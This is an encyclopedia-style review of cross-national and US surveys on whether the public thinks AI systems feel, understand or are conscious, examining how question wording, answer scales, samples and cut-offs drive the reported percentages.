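# Cross-national surveys on whether AI can feel, understand or be conscious

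## What surveys about AI minds measure

In surveys of mind attribution to AI, researchers ask members of the public whether chatbots, robots and other artificial systems feel or understand anything, whether they are conscious, and whether anyone owes them moral protection. Psychologists asked volunteers similar questions well before modern chatbots existed. Since 2022, these questions have become a regular subject of opinion research in many countries, and the published percentages vary widely. To interpret any one percentage, it helps to know what the researchers asked, how they worded it, which machine they asked about, who answered and when.

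Mind attribution means saying or believing that something has mental states, whether or not it does. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, separate two easily confused questions: whether a system has any felt experience (the ontological question), and whether people ascribe experience to it and on what basis (the attributional question). The answers can differ because the cues that sway people's judgement, such as a fluent sentence about feeling sad, need not correspond to the property that would produce experience on a given theory.

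A survey can show only whether people attribute minds to AI. If nine in ten respondents called a chatbot conscious, that would be strong evidence about what respondents believe and hardly any evidence about whether the chatbot is conscious. There is also no agreed expert answer against which to judge the public's. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that the experts do not know, and *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes them as deeply divided. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats sentience and consciousness as labels that people apply to things, rather than as facts about the things. The percentages it reports mean the same whether or not one accepts that view.

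People also may not mean what they say about AI minds. Shevlin contrasts ironic attributions, like a reader's sympathy for a character in a novel, with unironic ones, which the speaker would sincerely endorse on reflection. He adds that the line is blurred and that many users of companion chatbots may not know which kind they are making. A survey question, unlike casual talk to a chatbot, invites people to state a considered view, but someone who answers in a few seconds has not thought much about it.

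### LaMDA and ChatGPT

Two events in 2022 serve as reference points for dating the surveys. The first involved Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who checked whether the company's chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) showed prejudice. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), Lemoine was asking the system about religion when it produced the reply that it had a soul. On 11 June 2022 the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, and the story spread worldwide.

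Lemoine also published a transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). In the introduction, he explains that he and a collaborator joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. Those replies include statements that it is aware of its own existence and sometimes feels happy or sad. Google responded that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient and found no evidence for it and a good deal against it (the Post, cited in Prater's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, 2022). The company put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. It dismissed him in July, Israel Hayom reported in *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022).

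Lemoine and Google argued about the ontological question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Google's side and compared the illusion to seeing a face in the moon. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell thought LaMDA merely mimicked human speech, but she made a prediction about the attributional question that surveys can test. Michigan Public quotes her as saying, "If one person perceives consciousness today, then more will tomorrow."

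Most people could only read about LaMDA, but in November 2022 OpenAI (2022) released its chatbot ChatGPT as a free research preview. Shevlin notes that the underlying model was no major advance on its predecessors in raw capability. The differences were that OpenAI had tuned it for conversation and that anyone could use it. Before ChatGPT, survey respondents asked about machine feelings had to rely mostly on films and news stories. Afterwards, many could draw on their own conversations with a chatbot, though this doesn't show how much their opinions changed as a result.

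Anthis and colleagues have run the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) among adults in the United States both before and after these two events. The first round was in November and December 2021, about seven months before the LaMDA story, and they repeated it in April and May 2023. By then, "currently existing" AI referred to a different set of machines.

### Who answers

Surveys use a few hundred or a few thousand people to represent millions, so much depends on how those people were recruited. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of addresses, and can then use statistical theory to estimate the likely error. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for a reward. Researchers who use a panel commonly set quotas, or target numbers for each age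 group, sex or region, so that the sample resembles the census on those traits. Anthis and colleagues recruited from several commercial panels, balanced the sample to census figures for age, gender, race, income and education, and weighted the answers to remove the remaining differences. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, recruited 825 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, using targets for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Both teams call their samples nationally representative, and on the listed traits they roughly are. But the samples may still differ from the population on other traits. People who fill in online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with computers than most people, which could affect their answers about AI. Random samples can also be skewed, because people can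 decline to take part. Dreksler and colleagues also emailed a random selection of published AI researchers. The invitation reached 9,407 of them, and 6.2% ended up in the sample.

### The words in the questions

"Feelings" is the plainest of the terms and the one researchers are least likely to define. It covers experiences such as pain, pleasure or fear. In AIMS, respondents used a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") to rate how much current AIs have feelings, and a separate slider to rate how much AIs experience emotions.

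In a 2023 supplement to AIMS, respondents used a slider to rate whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have the capacity for understanding human values. A high rating could mean that the models handle the subject competently, or that something in them grasps what those values mean. Respondents could not indicate which they meant.

A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Dreksler and colleagues asked one group of respondents how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024. They used "subjective experience" as an umbrella term for consciousness and sentience, and a pop-up definition accompanied every later mention of it. Before defining anything, they had respondents tick which of eight capacities, including self-awareness, free will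 and intelligence, a being needs in order to count as conscious. Other respondents did the same for sentience or agency. This was a sensible precaution because people use the word "conscious" in many ways. In AIMS, by contrast, respondents rate from 0 to 10 whether the average robot has consciousness, without being given a definition.

Sentience is narrower, meaning the capacity to have feelings, especially good and bad ones such as pleasure and pain. Anthis and colleagues showed a short definition, with happiness and suffering as the examples, on every page where the word appeared. They asked whether any robots or AIs "that currently exist" are sentient.

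A being has moral standing if its interests count morally for its own sake. Dreksler and colleagues asked how far people agreed that society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake". The groups included humans, animals, business corporations, the environment, and AI systems with and without subjective experience. The phrase "for their own sake" excludes other reasons for being careful with a machine, such as its being someone's property.

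A respondent can accept any one of these descriptions and reject another. For example, many people might agree that a chatbot understands a question but find it absurd to say that the chatbot dislikes being asked.

### Agency and experience

The standard account of how people sort minds comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a family dog, a frog, a dead woman, God, and a "sociable" robot named Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain. For each of the 78 pairs of characters, the respondent judged on a five-point scale which was more capable of it. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction.

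Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings to give each character a score on each capacity. They then calculated how strongly the capacities correlated across the characters and applied principal components analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measures. They found two dimensions, which they named experience, the perceived capacity to feel, and agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and act. Hunger, fear and pain weighed most heavily in experience, and self-control, morality and memory weighed most heavily in agency. God scored high on agency and low on experience, which a single scale from no mind to full mind could not represent.

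The first dimension is much larger than the second. Eighteen standardised capacities have a total variance of 18, of which the first dimension accounted for 15.85 (its eigenvalue), or 88%, and the second for 1.46, or 8%. So characters who seemed capable of one thing mostly seemed capable of the rest, and judging by variance alone, one dimension would nearly be enough. The better reason for keeping two is that they predict different moral judgements. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connect this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. If the pattern carries over to AI, people's views on whether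 machines deserve protection should follow their views on whether machines feel much more than their views on whether machines think.

*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports that consciousness correlated almost equally with experience (0.71) and agency (0.69). The wording may have contributed to this, since it combined "having experiences" with "being aware of things". Someone who calls a chatbot conscious may mean either. Understanding how others feel fell mainly under agency, even though it concerns feelings.

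The division of mind into agency and experience rests on correlations across 13 characters, only one of them a machine, and on volunteers who followed links from other psychology sites. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the two-part conclusion premature. In their four studies, capacities fell into three groups relating to the body, the heart and the mind, and each group mixed elements of agency and experience. Anthis and colleagues list further schemes with one dimension and with five. Researchers on AI still use the terms agency and experience most readily, and these are good enough for sorting survey questions.

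### Five forms of question

The simplest questions are yes-or-no questions about a belief, such as the AIMS question about currently existing AIs, which includes "not sure" as a third choice. The answers directly give the share of the population that holds the belief, but that share depends on whether undecided respondents can choose "not sure" or must answer yes or no.

Graded ratings don't directly give the percentage of people who believe an AI has a mind. Sliders like those in AIMS produce an average, and someone has to choose a cut-off to count believers. Many researchers use Likert items, each with a short row of graded answers. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), users rate a chatbot on ten such items, including how "humanlike" it is. These items measure anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that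 is not human. A person can find a chatbot humanlike in manner without believing that it has a mind.

Some researchers ask people about an impression they remember having. Shevlin describes a question of this sort from Global Dialogues, a survey that reached people in seventy countries, about whether they had ever believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. Someone who truthfully answers yes might have believed it only briefly and no longer do so. Because a truthful answer can change from no to yes but never back, the number of people answering yes can rise even when current belief does not.

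Forecasts concern machines that may not exist yet. Anthis and colleagues asked how many years it would take for robots or AIs to become sentient, and allowed "already" and "never" as answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for a probability at each of three dates (2024, 2034 and 2100), and asked the others for the year in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The second version did not allow "never", which the researchers think may have led people to give earlier dates. Except for answers of "already", forecasts reveal little about how people see today's chatbots.

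The last form is a judgement of how people should treat AI. AIMS respondents rated their agreement with statements such as that torturing sentient robots or AIs is wrong, or that sentient ones should have legal rights. The word "sentient" makes these statements conditional, so someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can agree, without contradiction, that it would be wrong to torture one that did. Anthis and colleagues therefore also tested several of the statements without "sentient", and only those versions apply directly to the machines people already use.

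## How wording and answer scales change the percentage

A press release from the University of Waterloo in Canada reported that two-thirds of people surveyed think AI tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the public thinks it unlikely that any AI system now has subjective experience. Both surveys were of people in the United States and took place within about a year of each other, so differences between countries cannot explain the contrast. The questions differed, but much of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted the answers.

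Even American surveys differ from one another in date and sample. The Waterloo survey dates from the middle of 2023, and Dreksler and colleagues' survey from May 2024. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, repeated the Waterloo question in July and August 2024. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed answers about a robot that they and colleagues had collected before ChatGPT, partly from university students. None of the respondents had seen the chatbots of 2026. The best-matched pair is Dreksler and colleagues' survey and the 2024 repeat of the Waterloo question, because both teams recruited through Prolific, about two months apart.

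### Where the 67% comes from

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming ran the Waterloo survey and published it in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in 2024. They recruited 300 people in the US, stratified to resemble the population on basic traits. Respondents read a short description of ChatGPT and then rated its capacity for phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from 1 to 100. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 33% attributed no possibility of it to ChatGPT, choosing the lowest rating of 1, and 67% attributed some possibility, a group that includes everyone who chose 2 or higher.

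In the 2024 repeat, Colombatto and colleagues told respondents that ChatGPT was a chatbot made by OpenAI, that it had drawn attention for its "detailed and articulate responses", and that it had gained over 100 million users. The scale, taken from the earlier survey, ran from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Of the 410 people in the analysis, 175 (43%) chose 1. The researchers described the other 57% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT.

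The median rating for ChatGPT, however, was 6 out of 100, and the mean was 21.5. At least 30 of the 235 people in the "some possibility" group must have chosen a number between 2 and 6.

It is also unclear what the numbers between 1 and 100 mean. Someone who chooses 30 may be fairly confident that ChatGPT is not conscious, or quite sure that it is conscious to a small degree. The press release used the second reading ("some degree of consciousness"), while Live Science used the first, explaining 100 as absolute confidence that ChatGPT was conscious and 1 as absolute confidence that it was not. A person who chooses 6 is not saying that ChatGPT is conscious under either reading. Live Science nevertheless began its article by claiming that most people believe such models have conscious experiences "just like humans", and Colombatto said in the press release that for most of the public "AI consciousness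 is already a reality". The Live Science headline also described the respondents as ChatGPT users, although the researchers had sampled US residents in general.

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. A single survey cannot show whether using a chatbot raises people's ratings or whether people who already see a mind in it use it more.

### One hundred invented ratings

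The hundred ratings below are invented. They have the same median and the same share of people at the minimum as the 410 real ratings from 2024, and nearly the same mean and spread.

| Rating given to ChatGPT (1–100) | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43 |
| 6 | 17 |
| 30 | 22 |
| 75 | 18 |

Of these 100 people, 57 attribute consciousness to ChatGPT if a researcher counts everyone above the minimum of the scale, 40 if the cut-off is 10, and 18 if only those above the midpoint count. "Most people" and "fewer than one in five" would both be accurate summaries, provided that the researcher stated the cut-off.

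The figure of 18 depends on the invented numbers, but the real mean limits how high the real figure can be. Suppose a share *p* of respondents chose 51 or more. The mean would be lowest if all of them chose 51 and everyone else chose 1, which gives 51*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 50*p*. The actual mean was 21.5, so at most 41% of respondents placed ChatGPT in the upper half of the scale. The true share is probably well below that, because some people chose numbers between 2 and 50 and others presumably chose numbers above 51.

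A very low rating can reflect the opinion that AI is very slightly conscious. In the five experiments of *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants imagined future AI systems that were indistinguishable from humans in behaviour and appearance. On average, they thought such systems were about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. The abstract's premise is that most people think current systems such as ChatGPT lack consciousness, the opposite of the Live Science headline. But both descriptions fit a person who thinks ChatGPT is roughly as conscious as an ant, and an ant is very slightly conscious. On the 1–100 scale, that person would choose a low number above 1 and be counted in the 67%.

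The same way of counting produced an even higher figure in Poland. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 online panel members rated ChatGPT as at least minimally conscious on a 1–100 scale.

Counting everyone who answers above the minimum also makes a percentage unusually vulnerable to careless answers. Someone who picks a number at random from 1 to 100 has a 99% chance of landing above 1, but only a 50% chance of landing above the midpoint. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed too many catch questions during a quiz in the same session. If those 82 had been kept and had all rated ChatGPT at random, the share above the minimum would have been about 64% instead of 57%. That is close to a worst case, because the catch questions tested whether people remembered ChatGPT's last answer, and a person can forget that and still give a considered rating.

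The drop from 67% to 57% does not reliably show growing scepticism. Even if the samples had been truly random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points either way. The 2024 survey also included a new quiz, in which respondents could revise their answers after seeing what the researchers presented as ChatGPT's advice. About half of the respondents took the quiz before giving their ratings. They rated ChatGPT's consciousness slightly higher (24.2 on average, against 18.7 for those who rated first), though the statistical evidence for a real difference was weak. If the quiz had any effect, it probably made the drop smaller.

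### Asking for a probability

Dreksler and colleagues avoided the confusion between degree and confidence by asking for a probability. They also defined subjective experience for respondents, including both perceiving, such as seeing or hearing, and feeling, such as pleasure and pain. This definition is broad, since a system that could see but never suffer or enjoy anything would qualify.

Between 8 and 30 May 2024, 825 members of the public and 582 AI researchers took part. About half of each group gave probabilities for fixed dates, and the rest gave years for fixed probabilities. Everyone also gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would never exist. The table shows the median answers.

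| Question | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system exists in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Probability that one will never exist | 25% | 10% |
| Year when the probability reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the probability reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |

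The public's answers about 2024 in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues resemble the ratings of ChatGPT collected by Colombatto and colleagues that summer. The answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, and the ratings had a median of 6 and a mean of 21.5 on a 1–100 scale. In both surveys most people answered near the bottom of the scale and a minority gave much higher numbers. Dreksler and colleagues looked at the typical answer and concluded that people think AI experience unlikely at present, while Colombatto and colleagues counted the people above the minimum and reported a majority. Each team would have come close to the other's conclusion by using the other's method. At least half of the public in the Dreksler survey gave a probability of 5% or more, so they would have counted as above the minimum. At least three-quarters gave 25% or less, so no more than a quarter can have thought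 it more likely than not that an AI system with subjective experience already existed.

But the questions differed. Colombatto and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, while Dreksler and colleagues asked whether any such AI system existed, including one that a company had built but not released. Other things being equal, the broader question should have produced higher figures.

The AI researchers' answers also complicate the contrast that the Waterloo press release drew between a believing public and experts who deny that current AI could be conscious. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 was 1%, so at least half thought there was some chance. If every answer above the minimum counts as attributing consciousness to AI, then at least half of these researchers attribute it too. Three-quarters put the chance at 10% or less, which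 suggests that nearly all were sceptical but few ruled it out. The public was also sceptical, though slightly less so. However, few of the researchers Dreksler and colleagues invited took part, and most of them study machine learning rather than consciousness.

Dreksler and colleagues asked which of several tasks an AI system could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. Of the public, 68% said this of working as a therapist and 61% of acting as a fair judge. Only 31% said it of holding an online conversation so convincing that the other person does not realise they are talking to an AI. Another 64% said that this did not require subjective experience, so most Americans in this sample would not take a convincing chat as proof of it. The AI researchers surveyed were less likely to think subjective experience necessary for every task, with 43% saying so of the therapist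 and 21% of the conversation. Both groups gave a median probability of 60% that people would be able to tell if an AI system did have subjective experience.

### Thinking, feeling and having a mind

The mental capacity a question asks about can affect the result more than the answer scale does. After the consciousness question, Colombatto and colleagues asked the same 410 people to rate, again from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 particular mental states. The ten about intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, received an average rating of 59. The ten about experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope, averaged 12. Differences in respondents, AI system or date can't explain this 47-point gap, because the same people rated ChatGPT on both sets on the same day.

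The average consciousness rating, 21.5, was much closer to the ratings for experience than to those for intelligence. People who gave higher ratings for experience also tended to give higher ratings for consciousness, and the link with intelligence was weaker. In the 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, consciousness was linked about equally to both. One possible reason for the difference is that Colombatto and colleagues put "conscious experiences" in the scale labels, which may have drawn attention to feeling.

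Koban and Banks compared ratings on a scale with answers to a yes-or-no question. They pooled six studies, with a total of 967 participants, in which people watched or met a humanoid robot called Ray, controlled by a hidden operator. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed that Ray had each of 20 capacities, then answered whether it had "a mind". The capacities fell into three groups: feeling emotions and sensations; perceiving and acting in the world; and social and moral reasoning, such as telling right from wrong.

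In every study the average rating for feeling was below 4, the neutral point, so participants tended to deny that Ray could feel. Yet in five of the studies, between 38% and 56% said that Ray had a mind. The published table gives 70% yes and 30% no for the remaining study, but the regression results in the same article imply about 30% yes, so the two figures appear to be swapped. Across all six studies, 53% said yes using the table as published, or 48% with the correction.

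In the largest study, 410 participants from a panel matched to the US population rated the robot Ray's capacities. The average was 3.5 for feeling, 4.6 for social and moral capacities, and 4.9 for perceiving and acting, and 56% of participants said Ray had a mind. Someone summarising these results could truthfully report that Americans doubt the robot can feel, that they lean towards thinking it can reason about right and wrong, or that most of them think it has a mind.

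People who gave Ray higher ratings for feeling were more likely to say it had a mind. With the other two kinds of capacity held constant, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76. For a person with an even chance of saying yes, one more point would raise that chance to about 64%. The multiplier was 1.40 for perceiving and acting, and for social and moral reasoning it was too close to 1 to count as an effect. In the largest study, the ratings correctly predicted the answer for about 74% of participants, compared with 56% for guessing "yes" every time. Koban and Banks point out that people may first sense that a robot feels and conclude that it has a mind, or may decide that it has a mind and adjust their ratings to match.

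Identical wording did not guarantee similar answers either. In another of the six studies, also with a panel matched to the US population, only 38% of 176 people said Ray had a mind after watching videos of clearly moral or immoral behaviour. The figure was 56% among the 410 people who had judged morally ambiguous behaviour. This 18-point difference is too large to put down to chance, though it could come from the samples as well as from the robot's behaviour. A gap of 10 or 15 points between two surveys may therefore not be due entirely to their wording.

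### People with no clear opinion

Koban and Banks's participants had to choose between yes and no, even if they had never thought about whether robots have minds or thought "sort of". The percentages don't show how many participants this applied to.

Dreksler and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an answer to many questions, which can keep either side from reaching a majority when opinion is closely split. When they asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to compose music that evokes complex emotions, 46% of the public said yes, 48% said no and 6% said they did not know. Without the "I don't know" option, either side could have come out ahead.

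Generally, between 2% and 9% of the public chose "I don't know", but far more chose a midpoint when the researchers offered one. When asked whether governments should discourage the development of AI systems with subjective experience, 41% of the public agreed, 27% disagreed, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 7% did not know. The proposal lacks majority support among all respondents, but 60% agree if one leaves out the people who took no side. If the researchers had forced everyone to take a side, support could have been anywhere from 41% to 73%, depending on how the undecided third split. It would have been 60% if they had split like everyone else, but people who avoid taking sides may differ from those who take them.

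People also choose a midpoint for different reasons. Someone who picks "neither agree nor disagree" may have weighed the matter and found it balanced, may have no idea, or may want to get to the next question. Numerical scales have the same problem, though it is harder to see. A respondent who enters 50% as the probability that an AI system has subjective experience may be giving a real estimate or saying "who knows?". Dreksler and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their forecasts, and the public's median was 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the label "somewhat confident". Many of the precise-looking numbers in the table above are therefore guesses that respondents knew were rough.

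### Testing the wording itself

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would randomly split one sample and ask each half a different version of the question. One half might be asked "Is ChatGPT conscious?" and the other "Does ChatGPT have feelings?", or both might get the same question, with "not sure" offered to only one half. Any difference larger than chance would come from the wording. Comparing separate surveys cannot establish this, even if their samples match well.

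The closest comparison in the American surveys above is between respondents who estimated probabilities for fixed dates and those who estimated dates for fixed probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two formats in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. The medians at the upper end are harder to reconcile. Half of the public respondents given fixed dates put the probability at 60% or less by 2100, while half of those given fixed probabilities expected it to reach 90% by 2075.

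This is probably largely because the fixed-probability format had no "never" option. A person who thinks there is a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience cannot consistently name a year by which the chance that one will reaches 90%, and at least half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25% or more. The researchers also excluded answers of 9999 and above, which removed anyone who entered an enormous year instead. A reader who saw only the years would think the public is far more certain that AI will have subjective experience than it is.

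The definition may matter as well. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may become more sceptical if a question emphasises pleasure and pain instead of experience in general. ChatGPT's low ratings for fear and enjoyment would fit this. If they are right, a survey about "sentience" should tend to get lower numbers than one about "consciousness", at least among respondents who read the definitions. The Global Dialogues question is double-barrelled because it combines the two terms, so a yes may refer to either.

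Information given before a question can also change people's ratings. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people rated an imagined future system as more conscious if they learned that experts considered it conscious. This is an effect of information rather than wording, but the two overlap in practice because a survey's introduction supplies information, and asking whether a machine is conscious makes people consider the possibility.

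### Saying and believing

Even a well-worded question records only what people say. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might have. Peters orders them roughly by practical and epistemic commitment. Practical commitment is a readiness to say the sentence. Epistemic commitment means relying on it as true in one's own reasoning and, at the strong end, holding on to it despite contrary evidence.

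Several of the ten involve no belief. A company may describe its chatbot as caring to attract customers, which Peters calls strategic pretence. This has little bearing on surveys, since respondents aren't trying to attract customers. Conformist affirmation, in which people give the answer that seems expected of them, is much more relevant. They may do this because the media constantly describe chatbots in psychological terms. An introduction that praises ChatGPT's articulate replies, like the one in the 2024 survey, could encourage it. Other people may say that chatbots are conscious to show loyalty to a group, such as an online community of companion-chatbot users, or because they enjoy imagining it. Still others may accept the idea as a precaution, without judging it to be true, because they think it safer to treat a possibly conscious system as conscious.

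In-between beliefs come further along, followed by full beliefs. People sincerely state in-between beliefs, but these do not guide all of their thinking. Peters argues that a full belief can be reasonable. A first-time user who knows little about AI and meets a fluent, apparently sympathetic chatbot may infer a conscious mind from the same sort of behaviour that reveals one in people, and may give up the idea on learning more. Others protect the belief from evidence because it comforts them, and delusions are at the far end. All of these people could give the same answer in a survey.

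Peters cites Colombatto and Fleming's survey as one in which a majority claimed that ChatGPT was conscious. This overstates what respondents said and makes their answers seem more puzzling than they are. Someone who rated ChatGPT at 6 out of 100 did not claim that it was conscious and may sincerely believe that it probably isn't, so there is no need to explain the rating as pretence, conformity or delusion. Peters's distinctions apply better to people who chose high numbers or said outright that a robot had a mind.

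Sincere respondents may also mean something different by "conscious" than researchers do. Wyrwa (2022) reports in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* that, on the leading interpretation of experiments on the subject, people without academic knowledge of consciousness do not notice its phenomenal aspect, the felt quality that philosophers mean by the word. If so, some people who call ChatGPT conscious may mean that it is responsive or well informed. A definition like the one Dreksler and colleagues supplied reduces this risk if people read and understand it.

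One way to check whether people believe their survey answers is to see whether those beliefs affect what they do. Colombatto and colleagues asked respondents 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Respondents could change each answer after seeing a choice attributed to ChatGPT, which actually came from an earlier human participant. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. The correlation with taking the advice was −0.10, and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one. Part of the link with stated trust might come from response style, the habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the question. The advice-taking result is only weak evidence that people didn't mean their consciousness ratings, because a person can believe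 that a chatbot is conscious and still doubt its knowledge of geography. A more direct test would be whether people hesitate to insult or delete the chatbot.

Respondents can also understate their belief that machines have minds. Koban and Banks discuss earlier research in which people treated computers socially and then denied that the machines had minds. They suggest that people may have been unwilling to admit to a reaction that seemed to break a social norm. If so, some respondents may say no when they half believe yes, and more of them may say yes as talking to machines becomes more ordinary, even if their beliefs don't change. Neither Peters nor Koban and Banks measured how often people overstate or understate their beliefs, so there is no basis for adjusting a survey percentage in either direction.

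## How answers differ between kinds of machine

Survey results can depend on whether a question about "AI" names one chatbot, describes a humanoid robot, or leaves respondents to picture a machine for themselves. In a US survey by Anthis and colleagues, 20% of people thought that at least some existing AIs were sentient, but only 10% thought that ChatGPT was (cited in Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*). People who are thinking of a robot, or of a system they have only heard about, can also say yes to the broader question.

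When people draw on their own experience with AI, they mostly think of chatbots. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 89% of participants said they had interacted with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent. Of these, 97.2% had a chatbot in mind and 2.8% a physical robot. Few people have met a humanoid robot, but someone answering a question about AI in general may imagine one from a film.

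### Twenty-six entities on the same scales

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people living in the United States to rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities. The AIs included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, the humanoid robot Sophia and the robot puppy Jennie. The other entities included a rock, a plate, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. The participants came from Prolific and resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random and shown in random order, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

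Participants answered every question on a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). For agency, they rated how far the entity could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. For experience, they rated its capacity for physical or emotional pain and for pleasure. They also rated how morally wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved, and Ladak and colleagues averaged these two ratings into a score for moral patiency.

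| Average rating (0–100) | Agency | Experience | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 to 39 | 5 to 17 | 18 to 36 |
| Jennie (robot puppy) | 22 | 17 | 36 |
| Ant | above 39 | above 17 | above 36 |
| Adult human | 94 | 97 | 95 |

The article's text gives exact averages only for the entities at the top and bottom of each ranking, so the ranges for ChatGPT and the ant are inferred from their ranks. ChatGPT fell between the lowest and highest AI on every scale, and the ant ranked above all the AIs. For experience, ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Sophia scored slightly higher than ChatGPT but below the ant on all three scales.

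The ranking of the machines changes with the question. Among the AIs, Jennie scored lowest on agency and highest on experience. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency, at 39. The machines differed most on moral agency, for which participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and a Roomba scored 23.

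Some of these differences may come from the descriptions. Participants read that Jennie provides "companionship and emotional support", and that Cicero can negotiate and deceive. Many knew little about several of the AIs, so they had only a picture and two sentences to go on. Small changes in context can also matter. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research in which people attributed more mind to a robot after imagining someone treating it kindly. In a thesis at the University of York, Syme found that a machine's appearance and what it says independently affect impressions of its mind. A chatbot and a humanoid robot running the same language model could therefore get different ratings.

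A machine's position relative to animals also varies between studies. Ladak and colleagues note that participants in Gray and colleagues' 2007 study placed the robot Kismet between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency. In 2025 every AI came below an ant. The earlier study covered a wider range of abilities, including memory, and had people compare two characters at a time, so the difference doesn't show that people's views of machines have fallen since 2007.

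AIs scored higher for moral patiency than for experience, but their moral patiency scores are poor evidence that people think machines feel. The river also got a high score for moral patiency, although participants attributed almost no mind to it. Among the AIs, each extra 10 points for experience went with about 4 more points for moral patiency, and each extra 10 points for agency went with 2 more. But the same statistical model predicts a moral patiency score of 17 for an AI that scores zero for both. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency scores (Jennie, Sophia, an industrial robot called Spot and the Tesla) all have physical bodies, so a comparison of moral care for robots in Japan and the United States may not apply to chatbots.

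### The Awareness Attribution Scale

Ladak and colleagues surveyed only US residents. In *The Awareness Attribution Scale*, Sarda Gou, Ciupinska and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire that researchers have since used in two languages. They took 14 aspects of awareness from the philosophical literature on consciousness and wrote three statements for each. Then 98 people without academic training in psychology or philosophy picked the easiest statement to understand in each set. The final statements include "can have intense experiences" and "can plan actions to achieve desired results". Respondents rate how far they agree that each statement applies to an entity, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score is the average of the 14 answers.

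Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues translated the items into Italian for *The Awareness Attribution Scale* (2026). In each language, 200 people recruited through Prolific rated the same four kinds of entity.

| Average score (1–5) | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Robot | 2.83 | 2.68 |
| Dog | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Human | 4.90 | 4.90 |

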